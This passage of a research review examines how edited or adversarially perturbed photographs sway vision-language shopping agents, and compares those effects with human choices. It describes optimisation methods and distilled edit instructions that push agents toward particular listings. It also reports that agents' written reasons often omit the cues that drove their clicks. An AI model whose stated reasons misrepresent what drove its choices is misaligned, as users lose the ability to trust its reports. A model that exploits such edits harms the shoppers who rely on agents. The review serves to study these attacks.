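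An embedding model then converts each description into a vector, so that descriptions with similar meanings are close together. A clustering algorithm merges the closest ones into groups, then merges the groups, until all 100 descriptions for a task are in one group. The program records the grouping at several levels, halving the number of groups each time, from 100 descriptions to 50 groups, then 25, 13 and so on. At the first level, a language model summarises the descriptions in each group. At every later level, it summarises the summaries from the level below. The researchers call this Matryoshka summarization, after the Russian nesting dolls.

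The instructions require concrete wording, such as "addition of formal attire" instead of "formalization", and limit each summary to 50 words. A reader can trace any theme back through the levels to individual pictures, which makes the result easier to check than a single summary of 100 descriptions. However, a change that appears in only a few houses can disappear between levels, and the final lists don't include how many of the 100 pictures show each theme.

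For houses, the main themes are twilight, with purple skies and lit windows, and lush landscaping. The edited job candidates wear business dress and appear in offices or in front of a city skyline, usually smiling and looking at the camera. Hotels gain warm light, plants and more luxurious furniture, along with well-dressed guests and staff. Products move from plain backgrounds into lifestyle settings such as kitchens, gardens and city streets, often with a person using them. Some wallets lie open to show cash and cards. (Several of these changes, such as new patios, arguably alter the subject.)

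### Where the themes come from

The three search methods produced broadly similar themes, and Cherep and colleagues argue that this overlap points to stable properties of the evaluated models. That is plausible, but the methods also use the same image editor and similar prompts. The hotel prompts for CVPO and VFD list "ambiance, decor, amenities, participants, and/or staging" as possible changes, and the themes largely match that list. For example, guests may appear in so many lobbies because the prompts mention participants.

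VTG's critic received no pictures, but it still arrived at plants and warm light for hotels, twilight for houses and suits for job candidates. No VLM's choices between pictures guided the search, so these themes must have come from what language models associate with an attractive listing. The evaluated models may well share those associations, but the themes alone can't show that they do.

The lists also disagree in places. VTG replaced vibrant hotel colours with beige, grey and cream, while CVPO moved towards emerald, navy and ochre. VTG sometimes added vehicles to house pictures, whereas the other two methods removed them. CVPO's images easily beat VTG's, so strong colours and empty driveways might work better, but the pictures also differed in many other ways.

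### Why a named cue may have no effect

An optimised picture of a house may combine a purple sky, new hedges, garden furniture and a missing power line. If the picture wins its comparison because of the purple sky, the hedges are kept too, whether or not they helped. They then appear in the list of themes because they are common in winning pictures. Repeating the search wouldn't show whether the hedges helped if the editor usually adds them whenever it makes a house more appealing.

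A model's explanation of why it chose a picture only partly identifies the cues that influenced it. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compared the attributes that models gave as reasons for choosing hotels with the attributes that actually changed their choices. The two rankings of attributes agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, although brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence across the models.

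Such errors can also shape the themes, because CVPO and VFD act on a judge's stated reasons. If a judge wrongly attributes its choice to a lack of plants, the winning pictures may accumulate plants that had no effect.

A better test is to add the cue and measure the effect. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) does this by editing images according to a model's stated reasons and checking whether the model's decision changes. The result depends partly on the editing model. For a Qwen model, the measured sensitivity was 82.1% with one editor and 74.9% with a weaker one. A cue may therefore seem ineffective because the editor failed to add it convincingly.

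### Distillation

Cherep and colleagues tested their cues by distillation, combining the named themes into one instruction. For houses, the instruction covers twilight, landscaping, luxury additions such as pools, exterior updates and the removal of obstructions. The editor applies it to an original photograph in a single edit, with no search.

On hotels and houses, the distilled edits brought choices closer to those for the optimised images. On job candidates, they did slightly better than the optimised images. The researchers also tested the instructions on 20 new photographs per task, which had not been used to derive the themes. The results were similar, and the distilled edits did significantly better than zero-shot edits on three of the four tasks.

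The test applies all the themes together, so it is less clear which ones are responsible. If suits and offices produced the whole effect for job candidates, adding desks and tablets to the instruction would not change the result. Applying the five house themes in every combination would separate their effects, but it would take 32 versions of each photograph. Leaving out one theme at a time would take only six, including the full set.

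The distilled instruction also differs from the zero-shot one in ways unrelated to the themes. Only the distilled instruction has a sentence telling the editor to avoid "small superficial adjustments" and make substantive changes, so some of the improvement may come from bolder editing in general. The paper doesn't report the right control, which would be an instruction with this sentence but no list of themes.

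The distinction makes little difference to a seller. A CVPO search needs about 50 images, while a distilled edit needs one. Once someone publishes the list for hotels, any hotel owner can paste it into an image editor and get much of the benefit of a CVPO search without running one.

### Where distillation failed

For products, the distilled edits did worse than the simple request to make the product more appealing. Cherep and colleagues suspected that the product themes were too general, since the 100 photographs cover 20 categories. Showing what is inside a product makes sense for a wallet but not for a frying pan, and copper cookware looks out of place beside a bed.

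They therefore drew up separate themes for each category and repeated the test on new photographs.

| Version of the product image | Choice probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 33.8%–38.0% |
| Zero-shot | 55.9% | 53.5%–58.3% |
| Distilled by category | 59.2% | 56.9%–61.5% |

The paper concludes that the results "strongly support" the explanation, which overstates the evidence. Distilled and zero-shot edits both clearly beat the originals, but the 3.3-point difference between them has a p-value of about 0.1. Even if the category themes added nothing, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten.

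In the rerun, distilled edits no longer did worse than zero-shot edits, which fits the researchers' explanation. Comparing the general and category instructions directly on the same products would test that explanation better. The category themes are also based on only about five products each, so some may reflect the peculiarities of a few photographs. So far, there is good evidence that specific named cues matter for job candidates, hotels and houses, but only weak evidence for products.

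### What changing the web page shows

Yu and colleagues chose 48 changes in advance, rather than using a search to find effective changes and naming them afterwards. They applied the changes one at a time to an item on a web page. Each change affected a single property, such as the typeface or the size of the item's panel, so its effect did not have to be separated from those of other changes. The agents scrolled through screenshots of the page and clicked on an item, as a person would.

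High-contrast backgrounds, larger panels and early positions attracted clicks. Enlarging the panel from 0.8 times its normal size to 1.2 and 1.5 times raised the click rate by 12% and 20%, respectively. The target item was always first on the original page. With GLM-4.1v, a small open model, the item's click rate fell from 28% to 3% when it moved to the end. Typeface and text colour generally made little difference.

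The averages hide large differences between colours. A green background raised GLM-4.1v's click rate from 28% to 77%, but one shade of purple lowered it to 6%. Chance also helps push some of the 48 changes to the top or bottom of the ranking, so the exact order there is not very reliable.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the clarity of an item's photograph has little effect on how often agents click the item, while blurring the whole panel, including its text, lowers clicks a lot. The results vary by model, though. Blurring only the photograph reduced Qwen3-VL's click rate from 32% to 6% and that of OpenAI's computer-using agent from 36% to 23%. The two mildest blurs were among the five changes that lowered Qwen3-VL's click rate most, but the two strongest were not. Clarity alone doesn't easily explain this, and the paper offers no other explanation.

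A weak effect of blur also wouldn't contradict Cherep and colleagues. A slightly blurred forest trail is still recognisable, so the test shows whether an agent needs a sharp picture, not whether the picture's content influences it. The more important difference between the two studies is that Yu and colleagues' agents could read each item's name and details, while the agents in the four-task experiment had only photographs to compare.

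The click data also show why an agent's reasoning is an unreliable guide to which cues influence its choices. On the green background, GLM-4.1v clicked on the target in 77% of trials but mentioned it in its written reasoning in only 40%. It therefore clicked on the target without mentioning it in at least 37% of trials.

### Pictures against price and rating

A real listing usually includes a price and a customer rating, and agents respond strongly to both. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two similar products in an online shop. The agents read the code of each product page and saw no pictures, so the study measures the influence of cues that would normally appear alongside a photograph. For most models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points. For 13 models, a lower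 price had a significant effect of 15 to 34 points.

These effects grew when the products differed in fewer other ways. GPT-5's preference for the cheaper product rose from 24.5 points to 75.5 when the ratings were equal. Adding a promotional line, such as a claim that the product is a best seller, increased a product's chance of selection by 13.4 points in ordinary pairs and by 53.3 when both rating and price were equal. The influence of a photograph might grow in the same way. If so, the four-task experiment measured it under the most favourable conditions, because it showed no ratings or prices.

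The effects of ratings and photographs can be roughly combined for two of the models in both studies. GPT-5 Mini's preference for the higher rating was 73.8 points, which implies that it picked the better-rated product in about 87% of pairs, a utility advantage of 1.9 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The CVPO results imply that an optimised photograph adds about 1.2 to a product's utility for the same model. If the two effects add up, a lower-rated backpack would be chosen 13% of the time with an ordinary photograph and about 33% with an optimised one.

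GPT-4o responded less to ratings (0.7) and more to photographs (1.4). With the photograph, it would choose the lower-rated backpack two thirds of the time instead of one third, whereas for the other model the photograph would only narrow the gap.

The assumption that the effects are additive is the weak point. Cherep and colleagues suggest in the 2025 study that agents follow something closer to a hierarchy, choosing by rating when ratings differ and using price mainly when they are equal. Under a strict hierarchy, a better photograph would help only against products with the same rating and price. The MIT Media Lab, where several of the researchers work, describes one study as covering text and the other as covering images, and neither varies a photograph and a rating together.

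*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes a small experiment on how ratings change the effect of an altered picture. An agent chose between three packs of Diet Pepsi, and the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of the least popular one. When the page showed no ratings, this raised the pack's share of choices from 10% to 76.7%. When the pack also had a low rating, its share with the altered picture was 23.3%. These percentages match 3, 23 and 7 choices out of 30. The low rating therefore removed most of the picture's advantage, but the sample is too small to tell whether any remained.

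The altered picture contained written claims, unlike a picture changed only by warmer light or a better background. An agent that believes a written offer has some reason to take it seriously. Evening light provides no such reason, so its effect might disappear faster when a rating is available, or it might persist because the agent never weighs it explicitly. Qian and Kang showed that a perturbed picture can override even a stated price limit, but their method made expensive goods resemble cheap ones to the model, which an attractive background doesn't do.

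### Pictures against position

A product's position on the page can affect an agent's choice as much as an edit to its photograph. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents screenshots of eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the order, prices, ratings and labels. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its utility by 1.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.0 for GPT-4.1 and 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The CVPO results imply that a zero-shot edit raised utility by about 0.7 to 1.1, depending on the model. The studies used different products and mostly different models, so this comparison gives only the order of magnitude.

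The product photographs in these screenshots never changed, so their influence can't be separated from that of the brand and the product itself. Strong position effects remained when Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a plain list of product data with no images, so an agent can evidently favour a place on the list without seeing a page.

That second set-up may become common. If a marketplace sends agents structured data instead of a page, as some new shopping protocols do, a photograph can't influence the choice unless the agent also opens it. Visible edits matter most when an agent works from screenshots or compares photographs directly, and when the listings have similar prices and ratings.

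### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the four-task experiment on models released since early 2026. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-Flash on shelf images. A yellow frame multiplied a product's share of choices by 4.4 to 5.8. If twelve products started with equal shares, that would raise the framed product's share from 8% to between 37% and 48%. These models still respond to a visual change unrelated to the product, although a frame is a much cruder change than a new background.

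Kim and colleagues also compared the models' choices from photographs with their choices from product names. The two sets of preferences agreed only moderately, scoring 0.56 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement. Photographs therefore affect the models' choices beyond identifying the products. The models could read the shelf prices but considered them only when the instructions mentioned a budget, so appearance can influence their choices more when a customer's request is vague.

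Results seem to differ with text listings. In one writer's test, published by Search Engine Journal, nine current models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose Christmas presents from ten invented listings without pictures. Excluding trials with an obviously fake deal, the listing with the highest rating accounted for 78% of purchases and the one with a lower price for 16%. Though informal, the test agrees with the 2025 study about how strongly ratings influence choices.

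The same test shows that it is risky to generalise from one model to another, even within a company. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku bought it in 216 of 360. Updates can also change a model's choices. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Presentation may well influence current VLMs too, but the size of the effect has to be measured again for each model.

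## Testing people on the same visible edits

Cherep and colleagues also showed the edited pictures to people, to find out whether the changes that sway an agent would sway its user. In their first experiment, 64 people recruited through Prolific each made 30 choices between pictures in the original, zero-shot and optimised versions. In the second, another 50 people each made 32 choices between optimised pictures from different search methods. (A third experiment, with 40 people, tested a defence.)

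### Edited pictures against originals

People preferred the edited pictures by a wide margin. The table compares people's choice probabilities with simple averages over the nine evaluated models. As before, each value is an average over comparisons with the other two versions.

| Search method | Who chose | Original | Zero-shot | Optimised | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVPO | People | 0.289 | 0.588 | 0.663 | 0.075 |
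| CVPO | Nine VLMs | 0.280 | 0.553 | 0.701 | 0.148 |
| VFD | People | 0.299 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.128 |
| VFD | Nine VLMs | 0.281 | 0.532 | 0.728 | 0.196 |
| VTG | People | 0.301 | 0.622 | 0.615 | −0.006 |
| VTG | Nine VLMs | 0.299 | 0.569 | 0.667 | 0.098 |

The zero-shot edit alone moved people's choices by 26 to 32 points and the models' choices by 25 to 27 points. People's choices moved by 37 points from the original to CVPO's optimised version, the same as the two Claude models' and slightly more than GPT-5.2's. The comparison may understate how strongly people responded relative to the models. The models' figures leave out pairs on which a model gave contradictory answers, which makes their preferences look stronger, while the human figures include all 1,920 choices.

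Cherep and colleagues aimed to pay participants $12 an hour, but pay in the first experiment averaged $26.47 an hour, so people finished in less than half the expected time. Careless clicking would pull every result towards 50% and hide part of the effect. But people who only glance at two pictures may favour the more striking one, and might have chosen differently if they had looked for longer.

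### Job candidates moved most, products least

About a third of the comparisons paired an optimised picture with an original. The last column below comes from the paper's regression on those pairs, pooled across the three search methods.

| Task | Original to optimised, CVPO | Original to optimised, VFD | Optimised chosen over original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 0.186 to 0.721 | 0.143 to 0.727 | 83% |
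| Houses | 0.250 to 0.648 | 0.299 to 0.752 | 76% |
| Hotels | 0.339 to 0.679 | 0.407 to 0.655 | 72% |
| Products | 0.380 to 0.604 | 0.349 to 0.600 | 66% |

The large effect for job candidates makes sense, since participants had little to compare besides clothes and expressions. Some may also have preferred a slightly different face, because the matching experiment found the most doubtful identities in this task.

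The edits had the least effect on people when the images showed products, perhaps because shoppers are used to seeing goods on a white background and find those pictures clear. Some of the product edits were also strange, with sparkles and starry skies. VTG's optimised product images did worse with people than its zero-shot ones (0.481 against 0.589), though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

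### Whether a search helps with people

It is well established that people prefer the edited pictures to the originals, but the evidence that a search improves on the zero-shot edit is much weaker. VFD's gain of 12.8 points is statistically significant. CVPO's gain of 7.5 points falls just short of significance (p = 0.057), and VTG's search added nothing.

CVPO's search may affect people despite the p-value of 0.057. That p-value implies a standard error of about 4 points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between zero and 15 points. The top of that range is as large as the average gain with the models. The results also don't show that VFD works better on people than CVPO, because the 5-point difference between their gains is about as large as its standard error.

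VFD's result also depends heavily on the house task. Its search added 30 points for houses and 18 for hotels, but no more than 3 for products or job candidates. CVPO's search added nothing for houses. Part of this difference between the methods comes from the zero-shot pictures, which people chose 46% of the time in VFD's comparisons and 65% of the time in CVPO's, although the same instruction produced both sets. That gap is more likely due to chance than to VFD's optimised houses being more appealing, because people had no clear preference between the two methods' houses in the second experiment.

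### No clear winner among the methods

In the second experiment, people chose very differently from models given the same test. Averaged over the four tasks, people chose CVPO's pictures 52% of the time, VTG's 51% and VFD's 48%. Models chose CVPO's 70% of the time, VTG's 19% and VFD's 60%.

| Task | VTG | VFD | CVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | **0.532** | 0.495 | 0.472 |
| Houses | 0.490 | 0.487 | **0.524** |
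| Job candidates | 0.469 | 0.487 | **0.556** |
| Products | **0.538** | 0.460 | 0.511 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. CVPO's one-point lead over VTG is no evidence for Cherep and colleagues' claim that people, like the models, favour CVPO on average. In their regression, the task and the search method together explain 0.3% of the variation in people's choices. The corresponding regression for the first experiment, which also includes the version of the picture, explains 13%.

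VTG is the most informative case because its search never used a VLM's choices between pictures. The models chose its results least often, but people chose them as often as any others. CVPO and VFD therefore seem to have found some features that make VLMs in general more likely to choose a picture but have little effect on people. This fits the first experiment, where the zero-shot edit worked as well on people as on models but the searches added less for people.

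A seller could take advantage of agents by optimising photographs for them, apparently without putting human shoppers off.

### How much 114 people can show

Thirty answers from one person give less information than one answer each from thirty people, because someone who likes dusk skies will like them in every pair. The researchers account for this by clustering the standard errors by participant as well as by pair. Even with this correction, the pooled sample is easily large enough to establish a preference of 30 or 40 points for edited pictures.

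The results for individual tasks are less certain because each combination of task and search method rests on about 160 comparisons. For hotels edited with VTG, the optimised version gained 37 points over the original, with a standard error of nearly 8, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 52 points. The broad order of the tasks is probably right for job candidates and products, but the difference between houses and hotels may not be real.

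In the second experiment, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about 5 points for a single task and perhaps 3 for all four combined. The experiment would probably have detected a true difference of 8 points, but would usually have missed one of 3 points. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the studies lack the power to detect small differences. A gap as large as the models' 51 points between CVPO and VTG would have been easy to detect. The results therefore show that people don't share the models' strong ranking, but they don't rule out a weaker one.

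Pooling the responses also hides differences between people. Across the four tasks, participants chose the optimised picture over the original about 74% of the time. Roughly the same average would result if everyone preferred it in three pairs out of four, or if half always preferred it and the other half chose at random. The difference matters when an agent acts for one person, because the average doesn't show how much the edits influence that user.

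### How VLMs judge persuasive pictures

People and models can prefer the same version of a picture without judging pictures in the same way. *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) tested this with pictures meant to support a message such as "Consume enough protein". Four people had rated each picture's persuasiveness from 0 to 10. Park and Kim kept only the 562 cases in which all four ratings were between 0 and 2 or all four were between 8 and 10, then asked VLMs to sort the pictures into persuasive and unpersuasive.

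GPT-5 recognised 176 of the 178 persuasive pictures, but it also called 169 of the 384 unpersuasive ones (44%) persuasive. GPT-5 Mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL made that mistake on between 48% and 61% of the unpersuasive pictures. GPT-5's overall accuracy was 69.6%, barely better than the 68.3% it would have got by calling every picture unpersuasive.

This is consistent with the results on edited photographs. A model that rates too many pictures as persuasive may still rank them correctly, and a forced choice between two pictures depends only on the ranking. The pictures also had different purposes, supporting a health message in one case and selling a backpack in the other.

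People and the models responded to different cues. The odds that people found a picture persuasive were 0.60 times as high when it contained visible text, while for the four models the ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.47. A person in the picture made no clear difference to the human ratings (a ratio of 1.25) but raised the odds for every model, by a factor of 1.56 to 2.48. The guests and hands that the searches added to hotel and product pictures may therefore make them more persuasive to the judge model than to a traveller or shopper.

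Park and Kim also report that people's original ratings across the full dataset of 28,454 pictures agreed barely more than expected by chance, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 562 clear cases are about 2% of the total, so most pictures have no single human judgement for a model to match.

### Photographs and real bookings

Participants in these experiments did not have to pay for a product or stay in a hotel. Researchers, including Cuesta-Valiño and colleagues, have separately studied the link between photographs and bookings. Records from Airbnb, the home-rental platform, show how guests behave when they spend their own money.

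*What Makes a Good Image?* followed 7,423 Airbnb properties for 16 months, during which some hosts replaced their own photographs with ones taken by Airbnb's photographers. It compared the change in occupancy at properties that switched with the change at those that kept the hosts' photographs. Occupancy was 8.98% higher with the professional photographs, so a home booked for 50 nights out of 100 would be booked for about 54 or 55. In *Do Lower Quality Images Lead to Greater Demand on Airbnb?*, Zhang cites an estimate of 14.3% from matched properties.

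These estimates may partly reflect the hosts rather than the photographs. Airbnb offered the photographs free from 2011, but only 30% of hosts accepted. Those who did may have been more committed, and may have tidied the house or improved the description at the same time. Comparing changes over time removes the effect of any lasting difference between hosts, but not the effect of other improvements made when the photographs were added.

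The effects on bookings are also much smaller than the shifts in the forced-choice test, as expected, because guests can see prices, reviews and a map, and choose among many homes. An image editor can also add furniture, such as velvet armchairs, whereas a professional photographer has to work with what is already in the room.

A picture's content seems to matter as well as its quality. *Estimating and Exploiting the Impact of Photo Layout* found that an Airbnb listing's cover picture affects demand much more than its other pictures, and that a high-quality picture of a bedroom works best as the cover. According to Columbia Business School's *Smiling Airbnb Hosts Boost Bookings*, hosts who smile in their photographs get about 3.5% more bookings. The effect is largest for male and inexperienced hosts and when guests are more uncertain, which suggests that guests take the smile as a clue to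 how the host will treat them.

### Why people and agents might respond alike

One explanation is that the models learned human tastes. They were trained on pictures and texts made by people, in which expensive houses often appear at dusk and successful applicants often wear suits. The image editor was presumably trained on similar material, so asking it to make a house more appealing would produce a picture that suits human taste, and VLMs with the same taste would prefer it. This could explain why the zero-shot edits work equally well on people and VLMs. Features that a VLM selects during a search have no such connection to human taste, so they would carry over to people less well.

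Another possibility is that the edits convey real information, or would if the picture were accurate, such as the presence of a pool or the number of cards a wallet holds. People and agents would then both be right to use that information, and their only mistake would be trusting the photograph.

People and agents may instead share a weakness for features that are irrelevant to the decision. Attractive faces are a well-studied example. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on photographs of 462 people, with and without a beauty filter. Everyone wore identical clothes and a neutral expression, and human raters had found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter. The models had to choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". The filter significantly changed the answers in 86.2% of the 91 scenarios on average, and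 the models, like people, usually credited the more attractive faces with better qualities. The 86.2% figure counts scenarios, so it doesn't show how large each change was. A beauty filter adds no information about anyone's confidence or intelligence, which rules out the second explanation in this case.

The models could have learned this prejudice from human writing, so it can be both a learned taste and a weakness they share with people. Where a preference comes from doesn't determine whether it is a good reason to choose.

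People and models can also share a preference but differ in how strong it is. Kim and colleagues found that VLMs favour products near the top of a shelf picture, as shoppers do, but several times more strongly. But in their simulated shop, a "SPECIAL" sign multiplied a product's purchases by 1.40, close to the 1.37 to 1.54 measured for displays in real American shops. Yu and colleagues found that large items and bright backgrounds attracted their agents' clicks. They note that these features also attracted people's eyes in earlier studies, but they didn't test people on the same pages.

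### What would tell the explanations apart

The published averages can't show whether people and models respond to the same features of the same pictures. A useful first step would be to compare their choices pair by pair. If both chose the edited picture 75% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, they would still make the same choice in 62.5% of pairs, because both would pick the edited picture in 56.25% and the original in 6.25%. Agreement well above that level would show that they respond to the same features.

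To test whether the edits affect choices by conveying information, researchers could supply the missing facts and give people and models exactly the same corrected listings. If a survey confirms that a house has no pool, someone who wanted the pool should lose interest in the picture. If they still prefer it, the preference must come from something other than the belief that the house has a pool. Restricting the edits to light and cropping would serve the same purpose.

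Learned taste should vary by culture. Japanese and Brazilian hotel guests may like different lobbies, and a model trained mostly on English text should agree more with American guests than with either of those groups. If a cue works equally well on all three groups and on the model, it becomes more plausible that the effect comes from a more basic response to colour or contrast.

If participants who have a minute to judge each pair are less swayed by the edits than those who have three seconds, then their preference is partly due to haste. A similar test could show whether a model is less swayed when it reasons for longer before answering. The existing results can't settle this, because the researchers set no such time limits.

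### Agreement with people and the user's interest

If further tests showed that an agent's choices between photographs match people's exactly, the agent would help the hotel's owner predict which pictures sell. But the traveller needs to know what the room is really like. If amber light in the photograph would have misled the traveller, an agent that responds to it in the same way offers no protection.

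The Airbnb figures have the same limitation. They show that better photographs bring more bookings, but not that the guests who booked had a better stay. Clearer pictures may have helped some guests find a home that suited them, while others may have paid for a room that looked larger in the photographs than it was. Reviews, complaints and repeat bookings would be better evidence of whether a choice served the guest.

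Similar average preferences also don't guarantee similar purchases. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated customers modelled on human participants did the same kinds of shopping task as those participants, using Amazon's assistant, Rufus. Their conversations were about as long as the people's, but they considered a wider range of products and chose different ones. An agent that perfectly predicts what most shoppers would like can still pick the wrong backpack for someone who wants a plain, hard-wearing one.

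An agent's errors may also be more uniform than people's. Shoppers who disagree about which photograph is best spread their purchases across many sellers. A thousand copies of one agent with the same vague instruction may nearly all choose the same backpack, so the seller with the most effective photograph could take most of the sales.

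## Testing people on slight pixel changes

A perturbation can redirect an agent while leaving the photograph looking almost the same to its user. Elsayed and colleagues and several later teams tested whether such perturbations also affect people by asking participants to name or compare animals and objects. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks shifted participants' answers by a few percentage points. Perturbations from networks trained to resist such attacks shifted them much further, though these perturbations may change what the picture shows.

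### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose a program perturbs a clear photograph of a cat so that a network labels it a dog. Nearly everyone who has time to look will call it a cat, with or without the perturbation, so an experimenter can't detect a slight bias towards "dog" from their answers.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes such an image as carrying a predominant signal, the cat, and a subordinate signal, the perturbation. A network's decision depends mostly on the perturbation and a person's mostly on the cat. An experiment on people therefore has to weaken the cat's influence or remove it from the comparison. Elsayed and colleagues weakened it by showing each image for a fraction of a second, and Veerabadran and colleagues removed it by asking people to choose between two versions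 of the same photograph.

Some perturbations are too small to affect people in any experiment, so studies of people need larger ones. The perturbation in the well-known panda picture, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, is smaller than one step on the 0-to-255 scale for pixel values, so an ordinary image file can't store it.

### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

In the 2018 experiment, 38 people sat in a dim room, 61 cm from a screen. An image appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten masks, which are high-contrast random patterns that interrupt the brain's processing of the image. Each mask lasted 20 milliseconds. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session. At this speed people made mistakes even on clean images, which left room for a perturbation to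 cause more.

The researchers tried to make the perturbations as likely as possible to affect people. They added a layer to the front of each network that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does. They set ε, the largest change to any pixel value, at 32 out of 255. That is twice the largest value in the attacks on VLMs described earlier, and people could notice it on the screen. They also removed photographs that people could sort by colour, such as photographs of animals on green lawns, which were nearly always dogs.

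Adding any pattern to a briefly shown picture might make it harder to recognise, so as a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version contains the same changes, but they no longer line up with the cat. On two networks that were not used to compute the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed the answer on fewer than 1.5% of images.

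People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Veerabadran and colleagues estimated that it averaged between 4 and 9 percentage points. The upright perturbations led to more mistakes for 22 of the 35 people who judged pets, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged vegetables.

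The flip control doesn't rule out one other explanation. An upright perturbation may fall on the parts of the cat that matter most for recognising it, while the flipped one falls elsewhere. People would then make more mistakes with the upright one because they couldn't see the cat properly, not because it looked like a dog.

Elsayed and colleagues closed this gap with a condition in which both of the offered answers were wrong. For example, they might show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. The perturbations were slightly larger, with an ε of 40. Hiding parts of the aeroplane would give people no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", yet they chose the targeted animal or vegetable more than half the time in all three image groups. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, and the bias was significant only in people's quicker answers. This is the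 best evidence in the 2018 paper that a perturbation can push people towards a particular answer.

### One data set in two papers

The first experiment in the 2023 paper uses the same data as the 2018 paper, from 38 participants, of whom 35 judged pets, 24 judged spiders and snakes, and 32 judged vegetables. Veerabadran and colleagues state in their note on data that the experiment first appeared in the earlier paper, and all seven of its authors also co-wrote the later one. The evidence from brief viewing therefore comes from a single group of 38 people, recruited at the researchers' own institute.

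The second paper is more critical of the experiment than the first. In a new control, 50 people recruited online sorted the cat and dog images with no time limit. They misclassified 13.5% of images with upright perturbations and 8.9% of those with flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the original effect may therefore come from perturbations hiding useful parts of the picture. The gap of 4.6 points is within the range they give for brief viewing, so hiding could explain much of the original effect, though not the aeroplane result.

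### Two versions side by side

The other experiments in the 2023 paper used smaller perturbations and longer exposures. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, which stayed on the screen until they chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same subject, so participants couldn't base their choice on it.

The researchers used values of ε from 2 to 16, a range that includes the sizes used against VLMs in PriceBlind (8) and Preference Hijacking (16). They computed the perturbations on six networks at once. They also made the perturbations robust to rotating, shrinking and shifting the image, because participants would be using different screens at different distances.

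| Experiment | People | The two versions | Question | Choices above 50% in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat photograph perturbed to be more cat-like, and the same one perturbed to be less so | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | 396 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same one with the perturbation mirrored | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 points |
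| 4 | 389 | A photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", and the same one perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other trials, more like a truck? | 5 to 7 points |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, averaged over the four values of ε. "Cat" stands in for several categories, including dogs, birds and bottles. The bias appeared in every category tested and grew with ε.

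The question in Experiment 2 is natural, but the perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like might simply sharpen the picture. Mirroring the perturbation in Experiment 3 keeps its statistics the same. People found the unmirrored versions more distorted, though a further test indicated that they weren't choosing on that basis. The results of Experiment 4 are the hardest to attribute to sharpness or noise, because someone who always chose the sharper or noisier picture would give the same answer to both questions, and the results would average out to 50%. Participants tended to change their choice when the question changed. However, the question is odd, since they might have to decide which of two omelettes looked more like a cat.

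The effect is real but very small. In Experiment 4 with ε = 2, people chose the expected version 52% of the time. This is what would happen if the perturbation determined 4% of the answers and people guessed the rest. A network that hadn't been used to compute the perturbations chose the expected version 85.3% of the time, equivalent to the perturbation determining about 71% of its answers.

An effect this small can't be detected in one participant's results, so the experiment needed many people. Each made 96 judgements, plus eight easy ones that checked their attention. If the 96 were divided evenly among the four values of ε, the whole group made about 9,300 judgements at each value, with a standard error of roughly half a percentage point.

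People did not mistake an omelette for a cat when they had to classify single perturbed images directly, and they made few errors even with ε = 16. The perturbation affects comparisons in which people have almost nothing else to go on. It is also hard to predict which pictures will bias people, because the size of the bias for each picture correlated only weakly with a network's response to it (0.13 to 0.29).

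The 2018 paper suggested that people with unlimited time might resist these perturbations altogether, perhaps because of the brain's many feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack. The later results make complete resistance unlikely, but those connections may still explain why the effect is so weak.

### Perturbations that follow edges

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested whether perturbations work better on people when they come from convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, or from self-attention networks, the patch-based kind that most current VLMs use as encoders.

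When the two kinds of perturbation were tested separately, people chose the expected version 51.5% of the time with the convolutional ones and 52.5% with the self-attention ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But when another 396 people saw one image of each kind, both perturbed towards the same category with ε = 16, they chose the self-attention image 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance.

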